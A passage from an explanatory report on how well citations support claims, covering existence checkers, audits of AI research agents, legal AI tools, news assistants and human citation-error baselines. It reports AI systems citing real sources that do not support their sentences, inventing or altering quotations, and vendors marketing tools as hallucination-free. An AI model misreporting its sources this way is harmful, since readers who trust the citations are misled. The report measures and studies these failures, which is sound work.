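4. It compares the cited title with the closest one found and accepts the reference if their similarity is above 0.9.

Similarity depends on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. The usual formula is

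similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer title

For example, 16 of the papers they examined cite "AugMix: A Simple Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty under Data Shift". The real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Turning one title into the other takes 33 edits, and the longer one has 78 characters, so their similarity is about 0.58 and the program flags the reference. The researchers traced the wrong title to a "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. A reader could still find the paper, and it may well support the sentences that cite it.

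By contrast, *Perconti*, the real decision that the corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* misdescribed, would pass a lookup.

### What existence checks catch

Existence checks are most useful when a model writes references from memory. Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science and checked the 331,809 usable results with their program. Half failed, and the failure rate ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's. Web search made no consistent difference, but the researchers turned it on through a third-party service, which may not have activated the vendors' own search tools.

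Published papers contain far fewer such references. The program extracted 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on machine learning and computer security, and flagged 2,530 of them. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the flagged citations by hand and confirmed that 739 were invalid, or about one in 3,000 of all those extracted. Of these, 603 pointed to works that nobody could find and 136 had serious errors in their details. The share of papers with at least one invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the data cannot establish the cause.

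The figure of 739 is a minimum. The researchers also checked 400 citations that the program had accepted and found no invalid ones. That sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of up to about 0.75%, or roughly 16,000 citations in the whole collection.

The system in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares more details. It labels a reference fake if no matching work exists or if the title, authors, venue or identifier conflicts with the record, allowing for some differences in name format and preprint version. In a test on references from real manuscripts, it caught 444 of 467 fakes (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine references (5%). GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 338 of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1,358 genuine references.

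At these rates, among 1,000 references with ten fakes, the CiteAudit system would catch nine or ten and flag about 51 genuine ones.

*CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi et al., 2026) distinguishes invented works from real works cited with wrong details. In a test on 792 physics references, many of which a language model had altered, the system's F1 score was 98.3 for invented works but 81.7 for real works with errors such as a changed author or year. These errors are harder to detect because a checker must tell them apart from acceptable variations in how people write references.

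None of the three systems checks whether a source supports the claim citing it. GhostCite's program compares only titles. *CiteAudit*'s system checks bibliographic details but does not compare the paper with the sentence citing it, despite the subtitle "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?" Khajavi and colleagues explicitly exclude support from their task.

Existence checks also make mistakes. Just over half of the citations that GhostCite's program flagged were valid, and another 19% pointed to websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes how errors in extracting text from PDFs can produce false alarms. An identifier that loses its spacing can look invented, and a fragment of a table can look like a reference to a missing work.

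Despite these errors, an existence check is a good first step. A program can search for millions of titles, and anyone can repeat the search and inspect the result. A failed search can also be enough to reject a citation without anyone reading a source or deciding how much it may leave implicit. Human readers often skip this step. In a survey by Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 23 of 30 peer reviewers did not thoroughly check references.

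The lookup is essential because models don't reliably recognize invented references. When the same 13 models judged 100 references, half of them invalid, they averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. In CiteCheck's tests, web search raised GPT-5.4's average F1 from 62.7 to 73.1.

### Why retrieval leaves unsupported citations behind

Grounded generation removes most fabricated citations because the model only has to indicate which of the supplied documents it used. The software can then attach the correct title and link from its own records.

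A model that is given source documents can still write a sentence that combines findings from two of them, leaves out a condition, or adds something the model learned in training, and then cite one of those documents. The system doesn't compare the finished sentence with the cited document unless it includes a separate support check.

The share of citations that are supported is a product of two shares:

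supported = (share that exist) × (share of those that support their claim)

Suppose that when a model writes from memory, 60% of its citations are to sources that exist, and 70% of those support their claims. Only 42% of all its citations then support their claims, so the existence check overstates faithfulness by 18 points. If retrieval raises the share that exist to 100%, and 70% of those still support their claims, the supported share rises to 70%, but the existence check now overstates it by 30 points. Once every source exists, a system scores 100% whether or not it reports its sources accurately.

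### Working links in AI-written research reports

Onweller and colleagues measured this gap in reports by 14 models with web search. They took 130 research questions from two benchmarks and had each model write reports with links as citations. A program paired each sentence with its links and checked whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether the linked page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

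The table shows the results for the 11 closed models. The last column gives the smallest possible share of citations that were on topic but failed the support check. For GPT-5.4, 93.7 of every 100 cited pages were on topic, but only 47.7 supported the sentences that cited them. Even if every supporting page was on topic, 46 of every 100 cited pages were on topic but failed the support check.

| Model | Link works (%) | Page on topic (%) | Facts supported (%) | On topic but not supported, at least (%) |
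|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 | 18.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 | 33.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 | 29.7 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 | 37.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 | 46.0 |
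| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 | 48.5 |

The link check also doesn't help rank these models on support. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini scored highest on links but were among the three worst on support. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.03, where 0 means no relationship. Topical relevance predicts support better, with a rank correlation of about 0.55, but GPT-5.4 still ranks second on relevance.

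The three open models did worse overall, and most of their attempts produced no cited report. One of them, Pixtral Large, had working links in every case, but only 51% of its citations passed the support check.

#### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with seven different limits on how many times the model could use its search tools, from 2 to 150. Four of those limits appear below.

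| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported (%) | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The share of cited sources that supported their claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. A check that sources exist would have missed this decline, because the shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant both stayed above 92% throughout.

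Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that models confuse or misreport facts when they have to combine more sources. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it from other causes. A model that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. If it cites less often within each passage, the program will assign more uncited sentences to each link. A better test would keep the question and the relevant pages the same and add only unneeded documents to the model's input.

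Claude Opus 4.6's smaller decline is also less certain. At several limits, its percentages are consistent with samples of only 40 to 50 citations (for example, 30 of 49 is 61.2%). With samples that small, differences of several points between neighboring limits could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's overall decline is too large to explain this way.

#### How far to trust the support figures

Several features of the design probably make the support figures too low. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures, so some of the failed pages may have supported the claim. Backward assignment, which applies a citation to the uncited sentences before it, can also produce false failures.

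The accuracy of the judge is the largest unknown. Onweller and colleagues used one language model as the judge and reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they do not give its error rates. The correction formula from the previous section shows how much such errors could matter. The judge failed 52.3% of GPT-5.4's citations. If it caught 90% of unsupported citations but wrongly failed 30% of supported ones, the true unsupported share would be

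(0.523 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.37

Even allowing for such a harsh judge, more than a third of the citations would be unsupported, although every link worked. The gap between working links and supported claims is therefore probably real, but its exact size is uncertain, and small differences between models mean little.

The number of questions is also unclear. The main results include success rates of 83.3% and 96.7%, which are impossible with 130 questions but fit 30 or a multiple of 30. All the authors work for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. The firm did not develop any of the models compared, but it advises companies on technology and may benefit from demand for ways to check AI output.

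### Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

Legal publishers have used the existence of cited sources as a selling point. LexisNexis advertised its research assistant, Lexis+ AI, as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Each link led to a real legal document. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers were also correct and properly sourced.

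The researchers put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, between March and May 2024. They registered the questions publicly before the test to avoid choosing ones that would make the tools look bad. They read the answers and sources themselves. A separate reader relabeled 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them (Cohen's kappa of 0.77).

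Magesh and colleagues call an answer "misgrounded" if it misinterprets the source it cites for a key factual statement, or if that source does not apply. Their example is an answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded.

By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers, Ask Practical Law AI in more than one in six, and Westlaw's tool in 33%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review on a legal research website, reports a rate of 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate makes it look better than it was, because it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and accurate ones to only 19%.

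These rates count whole answers and include legal errors as well as bad sourcing, so they don't measure how often citations are unsupported. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake. "Misgrounded" is broader than "unsupported" because it covers sources that contain the stated rule but come from the wrong jurisdiction or are no longer good law.

In many of the individual errors that Magesh and colleagues found in AI legal research tools, the cited source was real but did not support the claim. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court decision *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land, without mentioning that the court struck down that law in the same decision. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten,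 Lexis+ AI offered a real case by someone else.

All of these citations would pass an existence check. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would pass too. They consider misused real cases potentially more dangerous than invented ones because a reader has to open and understand the source to notice the problem.

Their analysis of causes also shows why better search would not be enough. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, 61% involved reasoning errors, often after the tool had found relevant documents.

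#### What the vendors replied

Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that this version covered Ask Practical Law AI, while the company considered Westlaw AI-Assisted Research the right tool for such questions. The objection was fair because Ask Practical Law AI draws only on articles by the company's own lawyers. Magesh and colleagues then tested the Westlaw tool, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

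Thomson Reuters also said its internal tests had found a lower rate, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The article quotes another legal website's complaint that the vendors had not published their internal data.

LexisNexis defended a narrower claim in a post, writing that it promised "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". That promise covers whether the linked document exists, but not whether the answer describes it correctly. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) found that the company later changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the post's title.

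#### Newer tests

The 2024 rates should not be applied to current products, because the tools have changed. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult questions, so their results never represented everyday use. LLRX argues that people who still cite the rates against vendors are relying on an outdated study.

LLRX describes two later tests. In one, from July 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three legal tools, Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack, with ChatGPT using web search. The legal tools answered 78% to 81% of questions accurately, compared with 80% for ChatGPT and 69% for human lawyers. The test did not include the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools from the earlier study, so it cannot show how much they have improved. The figures also measure whether the answers were accurate, not whether the cited sources supported them.

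The other test was a randomized trial with 127 law students in late 2024. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, made about as many hallucination errors as students without AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, produced better legal analysis but introduced more hallucinations. This supports the case for retrieval, but the students reviewed and edited the work before submitting it, so the results reflect both the students and the tools.

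More recent products still have this problem. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer filed briefs prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters tool. According to LLRX, the Sixth Circuit found that the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading legal arguments. The lawyer had relied on staff to check the tool's output. The court wrote that citing real authorities did "not absolve him", because he still had a duty to verify what he submitted.

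## How often citations fail in published and deployed work

Medical papers misreport between a sixth and a quarter of the sources they cite, depending on how researchers count. AI systems have to be compared with a human baseline like this one, because a 20% failure rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people fail at the same task.

### Human authors in medical journals

Researchers have checked citations in medical journals since the 1980s. When a source doesn't support the claim, they call it a "quotation error", even if the author only paraphrased. They use "citation error" for wrong names and page numbers.

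In a major quotation error, the source does not agree with the claim at all. One early study found articles that made strong claims about Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention it. A minor error gets a detail wrong without destroying the meaning, as when an article refers to 42 patients but the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many researchers also count secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review article for a finding that came from another paper. These would often pass the "according to" test, because the review contains the finding.

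*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies covering 7,321 references. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) extended the analysis to 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. The table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All errors (%) | 25.4 (19.5–32.4) | 16.9 (14.1–20.0) |
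| Major errors (%) | 11.9 (8.4–16.6) | 8.0 (6.4–10.0) |
| Minor errors (%) | 11.5 (8.3–15.7) | 7.8 (5.7–10.5) |
| Secondary quotations (%) | Included in minor errors | 5.3 (3.3–8.5) |

The second analysis found a lower error rate because it counted differently, not because authors had become more careful. The first mostly divided the number of errors by the number of references, while the second divided it by the number of quotations, meaning the places in the text that cite a reference. An article cites each reference 1.56 times on average, so 100 references correspond to 156 quotations, and 20 errors make a rate of 20% by the first method but 12.8% by the second. When Baethge and Jergas recounted the 28 older studies in the new way, the total error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. They also found no trend in the error rate for quotations published from 1984 to 2022.

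Mogull (2017) had already shown the same effect in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*. He counted about 24 errors per 100 references, but only 14.5% of the quotations were wrong.

The new method may overcorrect. Of the 46 studies, 22 did not report how many quotations they covered, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number from the average of 1.56 quotations per reference. This estimate is right if the original researchers checked every quotation of each reference, but it makes the error rate too low if they checked only one. The studies with an estimated count averaged 12.7% errors and the others 21.5%. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 undoes the estimate and gives 19.8%, close to the rate in the other studies. This suggests that many of the 22 studies checked one quotation per reference, and that the true overall error rate is nearer 20% than 17%. Baethge and Jergas think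 their figures are more likely too low than too high.

Error rates in individual studies vary far more than the pooled figures suggest, ranging from 6.7% to 83% in the 2015 analysis. Some of this variation probably reflects how strictly the researchers judged. Agreement between raters (kappa) averaged 0.73 in the seven studies in the 2025 analysis that reported it, but one earlier study found a kappa of only 0.26 for minor errors. The rate of major errors is therefore the more reliable baseline.

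These errors also affect important citations. Baethge and Jergas cite Baethge's earlier work on psychiatric articles, in which 21% of the wrong quotations were highly important to the article's message and only 5% were negligible.

### Citations to well-known biomedical papers

Human-written citations have a higher error rate under a stricter classification. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) had five life-science students label 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited articles. The students marked 39.2% of the citations as errors.

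| Label | Meaning | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradict | The source states the opposite | 3.0 |
| Not substantiate | The source is relevant but does not back everything in the claim | 7.9 |
| Irrelevant | The source has nothing on the subject | 7.1 |
| Oversimplify | The claim simplifies or overgeneralizes the finding | 3.6 |
| Misquote | A number is wrong | 1.2 |
| Indirect | The source took the information from another work | 2.7 |
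| Etiquette | The reader cannot tell what the author is citing the source for | 13.6 |

The first three categories are major errors, 18.0% in total, and the rest are minor. The largest category, "etiquette", often applies to a string of citations at the end of a sentence, where the author doesn't indicate what each one contributes. Etiquette errors are not failures of support in the sense used here, and without them the error rate is 25.6%. Excluding indirect citations as well lowers it to 22.9%, close to what the medical meta-analyses found.

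The major category is still larger than in those analyses, partly because it includes sources that support only part of a claim. Human authors rarely cite a source that contradicts their claim outright, and much more often cite one that is missing some or all of it.

The labels are also less reliable than those in most of the medical studies. Kappa between the students on the accuracy labels was 0.18 in the first phase and 0.31 in the second, although they later reviewed each other's work and one of them checked the whole set. Sarol and colleagues left out cases where the evidence was in a table or figure. The sample was weighted toward papers that cite the same article several times, so it doesn't represent biomedical citations in general.

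### AI search engines in 2023

The first large audit of AI search tools is now mainly of historical interest. In February and March 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of four products. Human judges found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements in the answers, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the statement they were attached to.

| System | Statements fully supported (%) | Citations that support their statement (%) |
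|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 |

The widely quoted figure of 51.5% owes a lot to YouChat, which often gave no citation at all. The other three systems averaged 65%.

The second column, citation precision, excludes missing citations and is closer to what the medical studies measure. A quarter of the AI citations failed, about the same as the 25.4% total in the 2015 meta-analysis. The match is partly a coincidence, because the medical figure counts secondary quotations and is a percentage of references. The first column has no human counterpart, because none of the studies that Baethge and Jergas reviewed counted statements that needed a citation but lacked one.

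Results also depended on the type of question. Citations fully supported 63% of the statements in answers to factual questions with short answers, but only 44% in answers to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The same product will therefore score worse in an audit that uses harder questions.

### Medical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions using SourceCheckup, the evaluation system whose verdicts three doctors reviewed. The test covered about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the *answers* contained something that their sources did not fully support, a range that is frequently cited.

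The failure rate is lower when counted by statement than by answer. In the same output from GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the medical statements were unsupported, while nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

Together, the two figures also suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, 49% of two-statement answers and 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. Medical answers usually contain more than two statements, yet slightly more than half of GPT-4o's were fully supported. It probably gave good sources throughout some answers and hardly any in others.

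### News answers

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its material where possible, and journalists then judged 2,709 answers.

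The journalists found at least one significant issue of any kind in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing issue in 31%. Only the second figure concerns citations, and it covers more than whether a cited source supports the claim. It includes claims missing from the cited source, answers with no source, and sourcing claims that nobody could verify.

Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, or 18% for those three together. Many of Gemini's problems were missing links, so the 72% doesn't show that Gemini misreported its cited sources more often than the others did.

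In some of the examples, the cited source does not support the claim. Perplexity wrote that *Tagesschau*, a German news program, describes Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the *Tagesschau* page it cited does not contain that description. ChatGPT gave detailed figures for Chinese exports, many of which appeared in neither of its two sources. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

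Direct quotations allow a more exact test. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in them. In an answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity rewrote a union leader's words but kept the quotation marks. It also included two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want AI companies to give publishers more attention and regulators to intervene. They are also unusually well placed to notice when an assistant misreports their journalism. They did find an improvement on the BBC's own questions, where the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the second test, even though the second test used free versions of the assistants and the first had used paid versions of three of the four.

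In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% and the 31%, although the models tested had since been replaced. At the time of the test, ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash.

### Audits from 2026

The largest audit so far, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), covers ten AI models with web search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. Each model answered the same 11,200 questions, taken from 28 Stack Exchange question-and-answer communities on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and personal finance. The researchers then downloaded the cited pages and used GPT-4o-mini to grade, on a five-level scale, how faithfully each citing sentence reflected its page.

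Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% received one of the two lowest grades. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model, and was 42.3% for GPT-5. Intermediate grades were uncommon because most sentences either matched the cited page or contained something the page lacked entirely.

Seo and colleagues also graded whether the type of source suited the subject. A personal blog cited for a medical question would fail, for example. Overall, 27.1% of citations failed, with rates of 8.0% for GPT-5 and 30.1% for Claude Haiku. A tool can therefore choose authoritative sources and misreport them, or report weak sources accurately.

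The judge seems fairly reliable. On 200 samples for each kind of judgment, its kappa with the majority of three human annotators was at least 0.79. Suppose it caught 90% of the unfaithful citations and wrongly failed 10% of the faithful ones, which would imply a slightly lower kappa. The correction formula for verifier errors would then give

(0.306 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.26

so the judge's mistakes alone probably do not explain the high rate.

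Missing page content is harder to rule out. The program could retrieve only 58% of the cited addresses, and a page that loads may still yield incomplete text, for example if part of it appears only after a click. A claim drawn from the missing part would look completely invented, which is the most common pattern in the results. Comparing the judge with human annotators would not reveal this problem if both read the same downloaded text.

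Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the pages they could not retrieve were mostly forums. This argument is reasonable for the rate of unsuitable sources but not for the rate of misreporting, since they give no evidence that models misreport forums more often than other pages.

Audits of research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, have found both higher and lower rates. Onweller and colleagues found that between 23% and 61% of the citations in closed models' reports failed the support check. Goo and colleagues checked 300 citations to scientific papers and found between 4% and 18% unsupported, depending on the verifier. Their systems worked from a fixed set of retrieved passages instead of the open web, which is probably an easier task.

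### Why whole answers look worse than single statements

If each statement in an answer is supported with probability *p*, independently of the others, then an answer with *n* statements is fully supported with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 95%, a 20-statement answer is fully supported about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

| Statements supported (%) | Answers of 5 statements fully supported (%) | 10 statements (%) | 20 statements (%) |
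|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| 95 | 77 | 60 | 36 |
| 90 | 59 | 35 | 12 |
| 70 | 17 | 3 | 0.1 |

Failures are rarely independent in practice. If 5% of statements are unsupported and each answer contains 20 statements, the share of fully supported answers could range from zero, with one unsupported statement in every answer, to 95%, with all of them concentrated in 5% of the answers. This share therefore depends on how often statements fail, how the failures cluster, and how long the answers are, so a model can improve it by writing shorter answers.

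The abstract of *Verified Misguidance* reports that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, although the introduction puts the figure at up to 90%. A citation counts as misleading if it is unfaithful, comes from an unsuitable type of source, or comes from a page whose purpose conflicts with the question, such as an advertisement cited for a factual answer. The published breakdown implies that about 53% of citations fail at least one of these tests. At that rate, an answer with only four citations would have a 95% chance of containing a failure, assuming citations fail independently.

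Human authors look just as bad on this measure. Jergas and Baethge take 50 references as typical for a medical article, which makes 78 quotations at 1.56 per reference. With a major error rate of 8.0%, the article would contain about six major errors, and the chance of having none would be 0.92⁷⁸, or less than 0.2%. Nearly every medical article would therefore fail a standard that allows no major errors. Baethge and Jergas had planned to report the share of articles with at least one error, but too few studies provided it, so there is no measured human figure to compare with the response-level rates for AI.

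### Court decisions

Court records document many citation failures but don't show how often they occur. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with material that a party had apparently taken from an AI tool without checking. He labels the decisions by type of failure, including fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities, and a decision can carry more than one label. The original brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* had all three faults, while the briefs in *United States v. Farris* cited real authorities and would fall only under the last two.

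Fabricated authorities have been the most common of the three. An invented case is much easier to catch and prove than a misreported one, so this doesn't necessarily mean that AI tools invent cases more often than they misreport real ones. When the decision is real, an opponent also has to persuade the judge that the brief misreads it, rather than just interpreting it in the client's favor.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 briefs cite an invented case and 300 misrepresent a real one. If courts discuss the error in written decisions for 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, the record will contain 60 decisions on invented cases and 15 on misrepresented ones. Counting decisions would then make invented cases look four times as common as misrepresented ones, when they were actually a third as common.

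Misrepresented cases are also harder to attribute to AI than invented ones, which adds to the imbalance. Lawyers misdescribed precedents long before chatbots, so a judge who finds a misread case has little reason to suspect AI unless the lawyer admits using it. An invented case with a plausible name and volume number is almost enough by itself to suggest AI use. The database may therefore include a misrepresentation that appears alongside a fabricated case but omit the same misrepresentation when it appears alone.

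Other failures never reach a published decision because lawyers withdraw or correct the filing, the case settles, or the judge ignores a bad citation that does not affect the outcome. Growth in the database is also hard to interpret, since it could reflect more use of AI, more checking by opponents, more willingness to write about the problem, or more people sending decisions to Charlotin.

To turn such counts into a rate, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of briefs against the decision it names. The sample would also need to include briefs written without AI, because no meta-analysis like those in medicine shows how often lawyers misreport cases unaided.

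### Do AI systems cite worse than people?

The table sets out which of these figures can be compared.

| Comparison | Is it sound? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human error totals from 2015 and 2025 | Only after the recount | The first analysis mostly used references as its base, the second quotations |
| Human major errors and AI citations graded unfaithful | Roughly | Both count single citations, but the judges, rules and subjects differ |
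| Human error totals and AI citations without full support | Roughly | Secondary quotations need to come out of the human total first |
| Human error rates and the share of AI statements supported | No | The human studies ignore statements without a citation |
| Human error rates and the share of AI answers with a failure | No | One counts citations, the other whole answers |
| The broadcasters' 31% and any citation error rate | No | It counts answers and includes those without sources |
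| AI search tools in 2023 and 2026 | No | The questions, products, judges and definitions all changed |
| Court decisions and any error rate | No | Nobody knows how many filings contained the same faults |

AI search tools appear to misreport their sources more often than medical journals do. Seo and colleagues found that 30.6% of AI citations misreported their source, usually completely, while 8% to 12% of quotations in medical journals contain a major error. Sarol and colleagues used a broader definition and found 18%, which is still well below the AI average. The best model in the 2026 audit, at 12.3%, was close to the human range.

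Several differences make the gap hard to interpret. Medical authors write for peer reviewers and usually know their field, while the AI tools answered questions from 28 communities within one request. The people who checked the medical articles generally had the complete source, but GPT-4o-mini checked the AI tools' citations against whatever text a program could download. A fairer human baseline for a chatbot might be a web article or forum post by a non-specialist, which the medical meta-analyses do not cover.

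The difference between AI and human citation error rates may disappear when the AI's task is closest to what scientists do. Goo and colleagues' range of 4% to 18% for AI answers based on research papers overlaps with the human rates for both major and total errors. But the range comes from three automated verifiers that mostly flagged different citations, so the overlap doesn't show that AI matches human authors.

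AI tools searching the open web have therefore probably misreported their sources more often than medical authors do. The size of the difference is unknown, because none of these studies had the same judges apply the same rules to human and AI citations. A direct test would do this with human and AI texts on the same questions, remove the signs of who wrote them, and give the judges the full sources. It would need repeating because AI products can change within months, even though human rates have barely moved in 40 years.

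## Omitted contrary evidence and findings stretched beyond their scope

A text can cite every source accurately and still misrepresent the evidence by leaving some of it out. Suppose ten trials tested whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and three found that it did while seven found no effect. A review article states that trials A, B and C found a benefit, and cites those three. Each trial supports the claim, so citation recall and precision are both 100%.

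A better verifier would give the same result, because it receives only the claim and the cited trial, and neither shows that seven other trials exist. To notice the omission, a checker has to gather the evidence on the question first and then look for it in the article.

### Measuring what a text leaves out

The checker first needs a reference set, meaning the sources that a fair account of the question should consider. Let *R*₋ be the contrary sources in that set and *C* the sources that the text cites. Then

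contrary coverage = |*C* ∩ *R*₋| / |*R*₋|

The checker divides the number of contrary sources the text cites by the number it could have cited. A short text omits many sources, both favorable and contrary, so the checker should also calculate this share for the favorable ones.

| Trials cited | Favorable coverage | Contrary coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Three favorable | 3/3 (100%) | 0/7 (0%) |
| One favorable, two contrary | 1/3 (33%) | 2/7 (29%) |
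| All ten | 3/3 (100%) | 7/7 (100%) |

The first two texts each cite three trials, but only the first is one-sided. There are 120 ways to choose three trials from ten, so a writer choosing at random would pick exactly the three favorable ones less than 1% of the time.

Writers can leave out contrary evidence without meaning to mislead. In the lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher recalls regularly citing three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two, she failed to mention a fourth study with very different findings, although she had worked with its authors and knew the results. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review.

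Coverage also doesn't measure how a writer uses a contrary source. A writer could cite one of the seven trials for its method without mentioning its result. The measure should therefore count a contrary source only if the writer reports its contrary finding.

### Who builds the reference set

In medicine, systematic reviewers are well suited to compiling the relevant evidence because they search databases using published criteria. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (2018) shows how to record which trials a review cites. It covers trials and reviews of fat-controlled diets for people with heart disease. For each review, the researchers entered a 1 for every trial in its bibliography and a 0 for every other trial. Once someone has labeled the trials as favorable or contrary, each review's row of ones and zeros shows how many of each kind it cited.

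People can disagree about which sources are relevant. If four of the seven contrary blood pressure trials used half the usual dose, a reviewer might exclude them. An article that cites one of the remaining three would then have contrary coverage of 33% instead of 14%.

A simple count also gives every source the same weight. If the three favorable trials had 2,000 patients each and the seven contrary ones had 50 each, the favorable trials would account for 6,000 of the 6,350 patients. The small trials might have found no effect only because they had too few patients to detect one. An article that cited just the three large trials could then be a fair summary, even though its contrary coverage would be zero.

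The set of sources may also be incomplete. Some trials are never published, and others appear after the article does. A set built from the reference lists of existing articles omits any study that none of them cite, which makes their coverage look better than it is. Researchers who report coverage should therefore publish the list of sources, the search date and the reasons for each exclusion.

### Adverse authority in court

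Lawyers have an explicit duty to disclose some contrary sources. The American Bar Association's Model Rules are a template for the conduct rules that US states adopt. Rule 3.3(a)(2) forbids a lawyer from knowingly failing to disclose authority from the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to the client's position, unless the opposing lawyer has already disclosed it.

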